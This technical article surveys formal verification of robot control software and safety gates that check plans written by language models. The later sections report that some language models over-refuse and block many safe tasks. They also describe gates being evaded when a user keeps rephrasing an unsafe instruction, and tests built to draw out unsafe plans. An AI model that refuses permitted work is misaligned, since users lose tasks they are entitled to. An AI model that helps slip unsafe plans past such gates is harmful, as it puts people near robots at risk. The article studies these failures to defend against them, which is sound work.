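The translation starts from the description files that developers already write for GenoM, the tool that generates LAAS modules. Each file lists a module's services, the data it shares with other modules, and its codels, the pieces of C or C++ code that carry out the services. A translator turns the description into a model in BIP, a language for systems whose parts run at the same time. The BIP tools then generate a program from the model and link the existing codels to it. Bensalem and colleagues translated 13 modules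 of the rover Dala this way.

### Behaviour, interaction and priority

BIP is named after its three layers. In the behaviour layer, each component is an automaton that moves between a fixed set of locations by taking transitions. A transition may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the component can take it. The interaction layer consists of connectors, which link transitions in different components. A connector can require all its transitions to happen together, or let one component start and the others join if they are ready. The priority layer chooses between interactions that are possible at the same time.

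A program called the BIP engine runs the model in a loop. Each component reports which transitions it could take next. The engine works out which interactions the connectors and guards allow, discards those with lower priority, and carries out one of the rest. The components involved then run their codels and report again. Components interact only through the engine, so an interaction that the connectors exclude can't happen.

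A service such as GoTo becomes two linked components. One of them, the service controller, follows this cycle:

1. It waits until a request triggers the service, then marks the service as active.
2. It checks the request's arguments and reports an error if they are invalid.
3. It starts the service and runs the main codel repeatedly until the work is finished or fails.
4. It records whether the service succeeded, marks it as inactive and returns to step 1.

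Other components can read these marks at every step. A request to abort the service has priority over its other transitions, so the engine aborts the service when it can instead of beginning another step. It can't interrupt a codel that is already running.

The translation allows only one running copy of each service. In the original battery module, several devices could use the same request to start drawing power. The BIP version needs a separate request for each device.

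### The rule against driving while taking a picture

Dala's high-resolution pictures blur if the rover moves, so taking one must never overlap with driving. Each module has a message box, a component that receives requests and can either trigger a service or reject the request. By default, it can always trigger the service and never reject. To add the rule, a developer replaces this default with two connectors between the wheel module's message box and the camera's service controller:

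- Allow: trigger the drive if the camera service is not taking a high-resolution picture.
- Reject: refuse the drive and send an error report if it is.

The two guards are opposites, so exactly one of the connectors is possible at any time. If the developer left out the second one, a drive request that arrived while the robot was taking a picture would stay in the message box until the picture was finished. Two more connectors apply the same test to picture requests that arrive during a drive.

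A connector can also abort the service that is already running. The team used this method for transmissions to an orbiter because movement would disrupt them. The table shows how the two rules work.

| Request | Already running | Connector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | nothing | allow | the drive starts |
| drive | low-resolution picture | allow | the drive starts |
| drive | high-resolution picture | reject | the executive receives an error report |
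| high-resolution picture | drive | reject | the executive receives an error report |
| transmission | drive | abort, then allow | the drive ends and the transmission starts |

Requests to drive and to take a picture may arrive together. The message boxes share a lock that lets only one of them trigger a service at a time, so the first service is already active when the engine evaluates the second request.

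Other rules use the same connectors with different guards. One rejects a device if its power demand would take the total above what the battery's wiring can supply. Another rejects GoTo until the navigation module has successfully set its speed and parameters, because the rover might otherwise start at an arbitrary speed. Bensalem and colleagues also developed a simpler language in which a developer can write that one request must come before another, or that two must not overlap. A program then produces the connectors from these constraints.

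### Checking for deadlocks

Most rules stop the robot from doing something it could otherwise do. With too many rules, the model may reach a deadlock, a state in which no interaction is possible. Enforcing the rules doesn't prevent deadlocks, because a deadlocked controller breaks no safety rule. The team checked for deadlocks with a separate program, D-Finder, before running the robot.

D-Finder checks for deadlocks without listing every state. A model of five modules has about 2.9×10⁹⁰ states, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need roughly 10⁷⁴ years to go through them. D-Finder combines three conditions. The first describes the states that each component can reach on its own, the second describes the constraints that the connectors impose on all the components, and the third describes deadlocked states. If no state can satisfy all three, the model has no deadlock.

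Suppose services A and B share a lock. They would be deadlocked if both were waiting for the lock while it was taken. The components considered separately allow this combination, but the connectors ensure that the lock is taken only when A or B holds it. A waiting service doesn't hold the lock, so the combination can't occur, and D-Finder can rule out the deadlock without visiting any states.

Checking a single module took from 14 seconds for the antenna to 13 minutes 42 seconds for the terrain map. An improved version of D-Finder checked the laser, map, navigation, wheel and antenna modules together in about five minutes. The earlier version took over 40 minutes for groups of two or three modules.

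D-Finder can raise false alarms because its first two conditions may include states that the robot never reaches. In their earlier work on four modules, Bensalem and colleagues examined every potential deadlock the tool reported and showed that none could occur. The check also covers only global deadlocks, in which nothing can happen. If two modules blocked each other while a third kept running, the model would still pass.

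Some of the deadlocks on Dala were real and had nothing to do with safety rules. In the antenna module, a component took a lock and never released it. In the navigation module, four components waited for each other in a circle. The timer for incoming requests waited for the message box, the message box waited for the scheduler, the scheduler waited for its own timer, and the scheduler's timer waited for the request timer because the two had to tick together. The team fixed this by letting the request timer miss ticks while it was blocked.

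### A safety rule that froze the robot

One deadlock came from a rule against using old data. On the rover Dala, a laser scan affects the wheels only after the map and navigation modules have processed it. If this processing is too slow, the rover may hit an obstacle that its laser has already detected.

In the four-module version, the laser, map, navigation and wheel modules ran every 200, 40, 100 and 40 ms. An obstacle that appeared just after a scan could therefore take up to 380 ms to affect the wheels, even if the calculations took no time. At 1 m/s, the rover would travel 38 cm before it began to brake. If the map module stopped updating the map, the delay would have no limit.

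The team therefore allowed the navigation module to read the map only if it was less than about a quarter of a second old. A counter measured the map's age and returned to zero whenever the map module wrote a new version. D-Finder found that this rule could freeze the whole control layer:

1. The map module finishes its services and stops updating the map.
2. The map reaches the age limit, and the rule blocks the navigation module from reading it.
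3. The navigation module's scheduler can't continue without the reading, so its timer can't restart.
4. The modules' timers must tick together, so the map module's timers stop too.
5. Only a new map would satisfy the rule, but no module can now produce one.

A stop command would not help, because the navigation module's message box is already waiting for a service to end, and the blocked scheduler can't end it. If the motor hardware kept applying the last speed it received, the rover would keep driving while the software was frozen.

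One way to reach this state was to initialise the navigation module, start GoTo, then request initialisation again and abort it almost immediately. A tester would be unlikely to try that sequence just as the map was about to expire.

The first repair added a connector for old maps, which let the navigation module read the map and aborted GoTo in the same step. D-Finder then found almost the same deadlock, this time with GoTo already aborting. The connector could fire only if every transition was ready, and a service that is already aborting can't take the abort transition again, so the connector could not fire.

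The second repair removed the deadlock by making the abort optional. The reading now goes ahead whether or not GoTo is running, and the engine aborts GoTo in the same step if it is running. The engine always chooses the largest interaction available, so it can't skip the abort when the abort is possible.

The repair also changed what the rule means. The original rule prohibited reading an old map, whereas the repaired rule allows it but ends the drive. This is closer to what the rover needs, since an old map is dangerous only if the rover drives by it. But the rule still checks only the map's age. If the laser failed and the map module kept rewriting the map from the last scan, the map would always appear fresh, so the scan needs its own age limit.

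According to Bensalem and colleagues, an overly strict condition on one interaction caused the freeze, so replacing the shared ticks with real clocks would not have prevented it.

### Running the model on Dala

To measure the engine's overhead, the team ran the same short mission five times with the original GenoM modules and five times with the BIP versions. The rover drove to one location, took pictures and returned.

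| Measure | GenoM | BIP |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time, in hundredths of a second | 2,731 | 27,927 |
| Average processor load near the end | 6.3% | 52% |
| Length of mission | about 4.5 minutes | about 4 seconds longer |

The BIP version used ten times as much processor time, largely because the engine recalculates all possible interactions every cycle. The engine also ran continuously, even when there was nothing to do, and limiting its main loop to 25 cycles per second halved the load. The mission took hardly any longer because the rover spent most of it on physical actions. For example, driving 4 m took about 30 seconds, and sending one picture took about five.

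The team left all safety rules out of these runs to make the comparison fair. The figures therefore include the overhead of running the engine but not of checking the rules. Mission length is also a poor measure of safety, because the engine could react half a second late to an obstacle without noticeably changing a mission of four and a half minutes.

The evidence that the rules work on the robot comes from separate runs, in which the team injected faults during a more complete mission. The engine prevented the resulting violations and reported them to the executive, which took corrective action. Bensalem and colleagues present these runs as a demonstration and don't say how many faults they injected. Like the tests of R2C, these runs can't show how many dangerous situations the rules fail to cover.

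### What "correct by construction" covers

Bensalem and colleagues call the controller correct by construction, meaning that while the robot runs, the engine enforces both the standard GenoM rules, such as those on which services are incompatible, and the rules that developers add. If the translator and the engine are correct, no request from the planner or executive can break these rules, even if those programs have bugs.

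The guarantee does not cover the codels. It assumes that every codel finishes and has no side effects, but nobody proved this for Dala's code. If a codel enters an infinite loop, its service never reaches the next location. If the obstacle-detection code misses a rock, the robot will drive into it even though the engine is coordinating correctly. Projects such as SAMS deal with this part of the problem.

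The guarantee also applies to events as the model describes them. The picture rule depends on whether the drive service is active. If that service ended while the rover was still rolling, the engine would allow a picture, which would blur. A developer could prevent this by ending the service only after the wheel sensors show that the rover has stopped.

The construction doesn't guarantee freedom from deadlock either, since the data-freshness rule produced a deadlock that the team had to find and repair afterwards. It also doesn't guarantee timing. Dala's clock paused for 10 ms between ticks, but a tick could last longer if a component was slow, and the model couldn't represent that variation.

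### Adding time with GenoM3

Later versions added timing to the models. *Rigorous design of robot software* (Abdellatif, Bensalem and colleagues, 2012) introduced a BIP engine for models with time limits and divided the work between several processors. GenoM3, the next generation of GenoM, lets developers state how often each task runs and the worst-case execution time of each codel.

GenoM3 uses templates, which are scripts that generate a program or a model from a module's description. One template produces a module for ROS, a widely used set of robot software, and another produces a real-time BIP model. *Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots* (Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues, 2016) presented a template for Fiacre, a language that describes automata and the time limits on their transitions. The Tina toolset can then explore the reachable states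 of the Fiacre model. Tina can show exactly how a property fails, but D-Finder can handle models with more states.

Foughali, Ingrand and Mallet (2018), in *GenoM3 Templates*, used Fiacre to check whether every task in a drone's flight controller always finishes before its next turn. The controller has 13 tasks, several of which run 1,000 times a second. The check has to include waiting time as well as execution time, because a codel may have to wait while another uses the same data, and a task may have to wait for a free processor core. They used Tina to verify, in about seven minutes, that all the tasks meet their deadlines on four cores while the drone hovers. Three cores are also enough, but with two, the task that estimates the drone's position can miss its deadline.

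They also calculated that an outdoor robot called Mana could take up to 560 ms from sending a stop command to applying zero speed to the wheels. Most of this is waiting time, since the navigation task runs every 500 ms and the wheel task every 50 ms. A robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 1.12 m in that time, before starting to brake. This delay is t in the stopping-distance formula, here calculated from a model of the software rather than assumed.

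The bound depends on the accuracy of the execution times in the model. Foughali and colleagues obtained these times by running the modules and recording how long the codels took. A case slower than any they recorded would invalidate the proof.

Real-time BIP can detect such a case while the robot is running. Its engine checks periods and execution times, and can respond when a task exceeds its limit. In the first tests on an outdoor robot, the engine ran two of the four modules, and the other two ran as ordinary programs. *Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* describes its later use on a Robotnik robot whose models were too large for model checking. Monitoring could not prove in advance that the properties would hold, but it could detect violations as they happened.

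### Running the Fiacre model

An engine called Hippo can also execute Fiacre models to control a robot. According to LAAS-CNRS, Hippo is meant to avoid any difference between the model engineers check and the program the robot runs. If the translation and engine are correct, every run of the engine should also be a run of the checked model, so the robot cannot reach a forbidden state that is unreachable in the model.

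Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues (2021), in *Hippo and GenoM*, ran a fast outdoor robot called Minnie in this way. Processor load was about 5–10% above normal. On Dala, processor time increased tenfold, but the robots and computers were different. Hippo also reported tasks that overran their periods and modules that might be reading data before another module had written any.

For Minnie, the longest delay before braking was 141 ms, or 85 cm of travel, which implies a speed of about 6 m/s. The slowest codel took only 43 ms, so a designer using only that figure would have underestimated the distance by about 60 cm. The same team ran a drone with Hippo. Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues describe in *A formal toolchain for offline and run-time verification of robotic systems* (2022) how they added monitors to the running model that can prevent a collision or trigger an emergency landing.

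### Checking behaviour trees

Ingrand has since moved from the modules to the programs that command them. *PROSKILL* (2024) describes a language for robot skills and its automatic translation into Fiacre. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) describes a similar translation for behaviour trees, a popular way to program what a robot should do next.

The root of a behaviour tree regularly sends a signal called a tick down the branches. The nodes at the ends test a condition or carry out an action, and each returns success, failure or "still running". Above them, a sequence node stops at the first failure, while a fallback node tries its branches until one succeeds. A fallback with the branches "battery is good" and "go to the charging station" sends the drone to charge only when the battery check fails.

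Ingrand's translator turns each node into a Fiacre automaton. For a drone that surveys an area, the resulting model had about 49 million states, which Tina took 76 minutes to build on a server with 256 GB of memory. Tina then proved, among other properties, that a critical battery reading always leads within two ticks to an attempt to land, though not necessarily to a landing, because the model allows the landing action to fail.

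Another property was that the drone never flies above 6 m. Tina proved that the flight-level variable never exceeds 3, and the commands for the survey set the height in metres to twice that level. The proof therefore covers the height that the tree sets for the survey, but a gust of wind or a faulty height sensor could still take the drone higher.

Model checking also found a fault in a published example of a Mars rover that should fold its solar panels before a storm. Tina built the model's roughly 20,000 states in about half a second, and they included one in which the storm arrived with the panels still open.

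The main obstacle is still the number of states. The state space for one tree from Nav2, a widely used navigation program for ROS, had about 172 million states and took over an hour and a half to build. Ingrand says the number of states is hard to predict from the size of the tree, because a small tree with many parallel branches can be intractable while a large one is manageable. Several trees running together would probably be intractable. Ingrand also acknowledges the translator may contain bugs, and uses Tina to check individual node types against their specifications.

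These checks are too slow for a planner that rewrites the tree during a mission. Translation and compilation are almost immediate, so Hippo could still run the new tree as a formal model, with monitors to check for violations, but nobody would yet have proved the model's properties.

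## Safety checks on robot plans written by language models

A language model used as a robot's planner writes a new plan for every instruction, so engineers can't spend an hour model-checking each one in advance. If a user asks for the cup in the meeting room, the model returns a short list of calls to functions the robot already has, such as goto(meeting room), pick_up(cup) and goto(desk). A separate program, the gate, checks this list before the robot acts on it. The LAAS request checker compares commands with rules one request at a time, whereas a gate can check the whole plan against rules about the order of events.

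### Rules about time

Designers often write such rules in linear temporal logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains how this logic is used in robotics. Its basic parts are statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". It combines them using "and", "or" and "not", along with words for time, including "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

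Take the rule "never enter the meeting room while a person is in it". Let R mean that the robot is in the room and P that a person is. One translation is

always not (R and P).

Another is

always (if P and not R, then next not R).

Suppose the robot waits outside until the person leaves and then goes in, and the person comes back.

| Step | Person in room | Robot in room | First version | Second version |
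|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | kept | kept |
| 2 | no | no | kept | kept |
| 3 | no | yes | kept | kept |
| 4 | yes | yes | broken | kept |

The first version forbids the robot to share the room with the person, but the robot can't guarantee this because it doesn't control where the person goes. The second only forbids the robot to enter an occupied room. The English sentence is closer to the second, but a designer who worries about the arm hitting someone probably wants the first.

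To check a plan, a program turns the rule into a monitor, a small automaton that reads the plan one step at a time and enters a "bad" state if a step breaks the rule. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) was an early paper that applied such rules to language-model planners.

### RoboGuard: fitting the rules to the map

Temporal logic needs exact statements, but a designer may only be able to write a general rule such as "do not harm anyone". *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a second language model to translate such rules into exact statements. This guard model receives the designer's rules, a list of the robot's functions and the robot's current map of regions, objects and the connections between them. For each rule, it writes temporal-logic versions that name actual places and objects on the map. It doesn't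 receive the user's instruction, so the wording of the instruction can't influence it.

A conventional program then checks the plan with a monitor built from these rules. If the plan breaks none of them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the program discards the plan and leaves the robot with only the safety rules to follow. If those rules are all prohibitions, the robot can satisfy them by standing still.

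In tests designed to elicit unsafe plans, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot would have carried out from over 92% to below 3%, though the share was about 5% in the hardest tests. All ten safe tasks still went ahead.

### SafeGate: checking the instruction first

RoboGuard checks plans for rule violations. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which first checks whether the robot should attempt the task at all and can ask the user for missing information.

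Suppose a parent tells the robot to bring hot coffee to their daughter. A language model lists possible hazards in the task itself, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. At each of these three levels, it checks for physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that would remain after the task is done. It also lists missing information, such as the daughter's age.

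The next stage matches each hazard to a template in a library written by people. A template for hot liquids might require a lid on the cup and a minimum distance from children. A fixed set of rules then makes the decision:

1. If a severe hazard can't be prevented, reject the task.
2. If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask the user.
3. If a hazard has no template, wait until someone writes one.
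4. If critical information is missing, or a critical hazard is uncertain, ask the user.
5. Otherwise, authorise the task.

SafeGate would therefore ask how old the daughter is. If she is an adult, it authorises the task and combines the matching templates into a contract. The contract contains invariants, which must always be true (the cup has a lid); guards, which must be true before a particular action (she is ready to take the cup); and abort conditions, which stop the robot (a child is within half a metre).

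The planner's prompt includes the contract. Once the planner has written a plan, a verifier simulates it symbolically, updating a list of facts such as where the cup is and which doors are open, and checks each step against the contract. If the planner can't repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the task. During execution, a monitor checks the guards and abort conditions before each action, and the invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner can't restart it.

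### 230 benchmark tasks

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with four other methods on 230 written tasks, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 safe and the rest ambiguous. They simply asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a verdict. SELP, an earlier system, extracts temporal-logic constraints from the command. In the table, a safe task counts as blocked if the method rejected it or asked a question first.

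| Method | Unsafe tasks authorised | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 of 100 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 100 | 40 of 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 100 | 73 of 83 |
| SELP | 26 of 100 | 12 of 83 |
| RoboGuard | 39 of 100 | 21 of 83 |

SafeGate was the only method that did well in both columns. It authorised none of the 100 unsafe tasks, so by the rule of thumb used for the lunar rover's laser, its true rate of authorising unsafe tasks is below about 3% for tasks like these. But SafeGate's developers created the benchmark, which favours methods that can ask questions over RoboGuard and SELP, two methods that can only accept or reject. SafeGate asked about only 28% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 91% for GPT-4o.

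The benchmark tested only the decision to authorise a task. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts and the monitor on a real robot but report those results only in general terms. In a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. That test included no safe tasks, so a gate that blocked everything would also have got a perfect score.

### GARV: checking every route

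A gate can have the right rule and the right map and still pass a dangerous plan. The command goto(hall) names only the destination, but the robot may cross a construction area to get there. If the rule is "never enter the construction area", a monitor that checks only the plan detects no violation.

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the gate an action contract, which lists the routes that each command may produce. (It is unrelated to SafeGate's contract.) Suppose the robot is at its dock, and two equally short routes lead to the hall, one along a corridor and the other through the construction area. GARV checks both, tracking the robot's position, the monitor's state and the current command in the plan. The construction route puts the monitor in its bad state, so GARV does not certify the plan and returns that route as the reason.

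Checking only the navigation program's usual route isn't enough, because the program might choose the other one next time. If the gate can set the program's route, GARV also searches for the most efficient safe one, here the corridor. If it can't, a safe route doesn't help, because the program might not take it.

The search always ends because the number of combinations is finite. With 100 regions, a monitor with two states and a plan of five commands, there are at most 100 × 2 × 6 = 1,200 combinations. If GARV finds no violation, it returns a certificate that every route in the contract obeys the rule. Das and colleagues prove that the certificate is correct if the contract includes everything the robot's software might do and the monitor recognises every violation. A new doorway missing from the map, or undocumented movement during an "inspect" command, would invalidate the certificate.

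In 28 constructed cases, GARV exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the right verdict on the other 16. A more realistic test of 14 cases used plans from SPINE, a language-model planner, and rules from RoboGuard. In two cases, RoboGuard correctly wrote a rule against entering the construction area but then passed a plan that led through it, because the plan mentioned only the laboratory on the other side. Five other cases produced no verdict because SPINE wrote its inspection commands in a form that RoboGuard's checker couldn't read. A deployed safety check would have to refuse such plans, although two of the five were safe.

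Das and colleagues also ran 90 searches on 30 generated maps, each with a forbidden region on the shortest route. GARV found a safe detour in 72 searches, and in the other 18 no safe detour existed within the permitted length. Deleting the forbidden region from the map and searching again gave the same answers in all 90. GARV is more useful for certifying a whole set of routes, and for rules that depend on history, such as "do not enter the workshop until you have passed the checkpoint". None of these tests used a moving robot, and the maps never changed while a plan was running.

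### Steins;Gate Drive: forecasts that expire

A plan that was safe when the gate checked it may be unsafe a few seconds later, particularly on a road. In *Steins;Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) study a simulated car whose language model takes about four seconds to respond. At 70 km/h, the car travels 78 m in that time.

Their system has the language model choose among several predicted futures and store its choice as a forecast. The forecast includes an action, a time limit on its use, and conditions that a simple program can test. For example, the forecast might remain valid only while the gap to the car in front is at least 12 m and no collision is less than two seconds away. The program tests these conditions at every one-second step. If one fails or the time runs out, the car takes a fallback action chosen by a fixed scoring formula, and the system requests a new forecast.

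Qiu and Schotten measure the remaining delay as the time the model calls take minus the time for which the forecast may be used. The delay was 3.07 s with one-second forecasts and −0.01 s with four-second forecasts, which lasted just long enough to cover the calls. Longer forecasts made the car drive more slowly. Its average speed was 73 km/h with one-second forecasts, 69 km/h with four-second ones and 50 km/h with twelve-second ones.

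The car never crashed in these tests, but each setting had only ten runs of 20 steps in ordinary motorway traffic. The same language model also had no crashes when it chose every action directly, so the tests measure delay and don't show a gain in safety. Steins;Gate Drive has no proof that its fallback action will prevent failure, whereas the planner in CIRCA, which also puts slow planning above fast reactions, proves that the reactions will prevent failure in its model of the world.

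### What the gate's verdict depends on

RoboGuard comes with a theorem that the robot will obey the safety rules whatever the planner proposes. The theorem covers only the rules that the guard model wrote, and most of the risk lies in the ones it failed to write. In some tests, for instance, the guard model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped it from reasoning step by step before it wrote the rules, the share of unsafe plans that got through rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the theorem held in both cases.

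The planner and the guard model in these tests were both based on GPT-4o, so they may have missed the same dangers. R2C, the LAAS checker, caught its planner's mistakes because people had written its constraints separately.

SafeGate applies fixed decision rules to a list of hazards, but a language model supplies that list. If the model misses different hazards depending on how an instruction is worded, a user who keeps rephrasing an unsafe instruction is more likely to get it past SafeGate. A planner that keeps retrying has the same effect.

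The rules also apply only to what is on the map. In one of RoboGuard's tests, the map showed no people at first, so the guard model wrote no rule to protect people until the robot had found someone. In the meeting-room example, the gate will let the robot in if its map is a minute old and someone has entered since, or if the vision system has labelled a person asleep under a blanket as a sofa. A mannequin labelled as a person would keep the robot out unnecessarily.

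### Adding a motion-level layer

SafeGate's monitor checks the contract only between actions, and a single action may be long. If the robot takes 20 seconds to carry the coffee 10 m, a child can run in front of it and be hit before the next check. The robot needs a layer that runs many times a second and can brake or correct the commands sent to the motors, such as the stopping reflexes of mobile robots or command filters based on barrier functions.

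Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for both layers because each misses dangers that the other can detect. A motion-level filter can prevent a collision, but it won't stop a robot from placing a soft toy on a hot stove, since the movement is smooth. A plan-level gate can forbid that, but it can't guarantee that the arm won't hit someone on the way.

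In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that no single layer can ever be enough. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Before it sets off, a first layer can check that the plan respects the residents' rest hours. A second layer checks current sensor data, because only those data can show that one of the rooms is closed for a medical procedure. Only a third layer, which runs while the robot moves, can respond when a resident steps into the corridor.

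This argument shows that the robot needs checks at three different times, but not that the checks must be separate programs. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could contain all three stages. The practical reason to separate them is that engineers can then test each one and estimate how often it fails. If each layer works in 99% of tasks, all three work in at least 97%, even if their failures aren't independent. A failure rate of up to 3% is still high for a care home, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for estimating such figures for language models.

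### The cost in refused tasks

SafeGate blocked 7% of the safe tasks in its benchmark. At that rate, a household robot given 50 safe instructions a day would refuse or question three or four. Fighter pilots may switch off a safety system after one false recovery, and household users are unlikely to be more patient. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) also finds that false alarms are the main reason robots with such gates complete fewer safe tasks.

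Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, makes the trade-off explicit by giving each mistake a cost. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear and safe one costs 4, asking an unnecessary question about a safe one costs 1, and asking about an unsafe one costs 2. Suppose the gate believes that an instruction is safe with probability p and unsafe otherwise. Carrying it out has an expected cost of 20(1 − p), and asking has an expected cost of p + 2(1 − p). Carrying it out is therefore cheaper only if

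p > 18/19,

or about 95%. If an unsafe action cost 100 instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 99%. The gate would then ask more questions, but it would not refuse more tasks.

Derner tested the gate on written instructions with three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. With the gate, the models carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six configurations. On household tasks, they carried out 72% of the clear instructions straight away, compared with 92% when a single prompt to execute, ask or refuse replaced the gate. The gate also needed eleven model responses per decision instead of one.

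By Derner's costs, the gate still did much better on the household tasks, averaging 0.28 per instruction compared with 0.83 for the single prompt. But the single prompt let through only one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions, so hardly any of the difference came from preventing dangerous actions.
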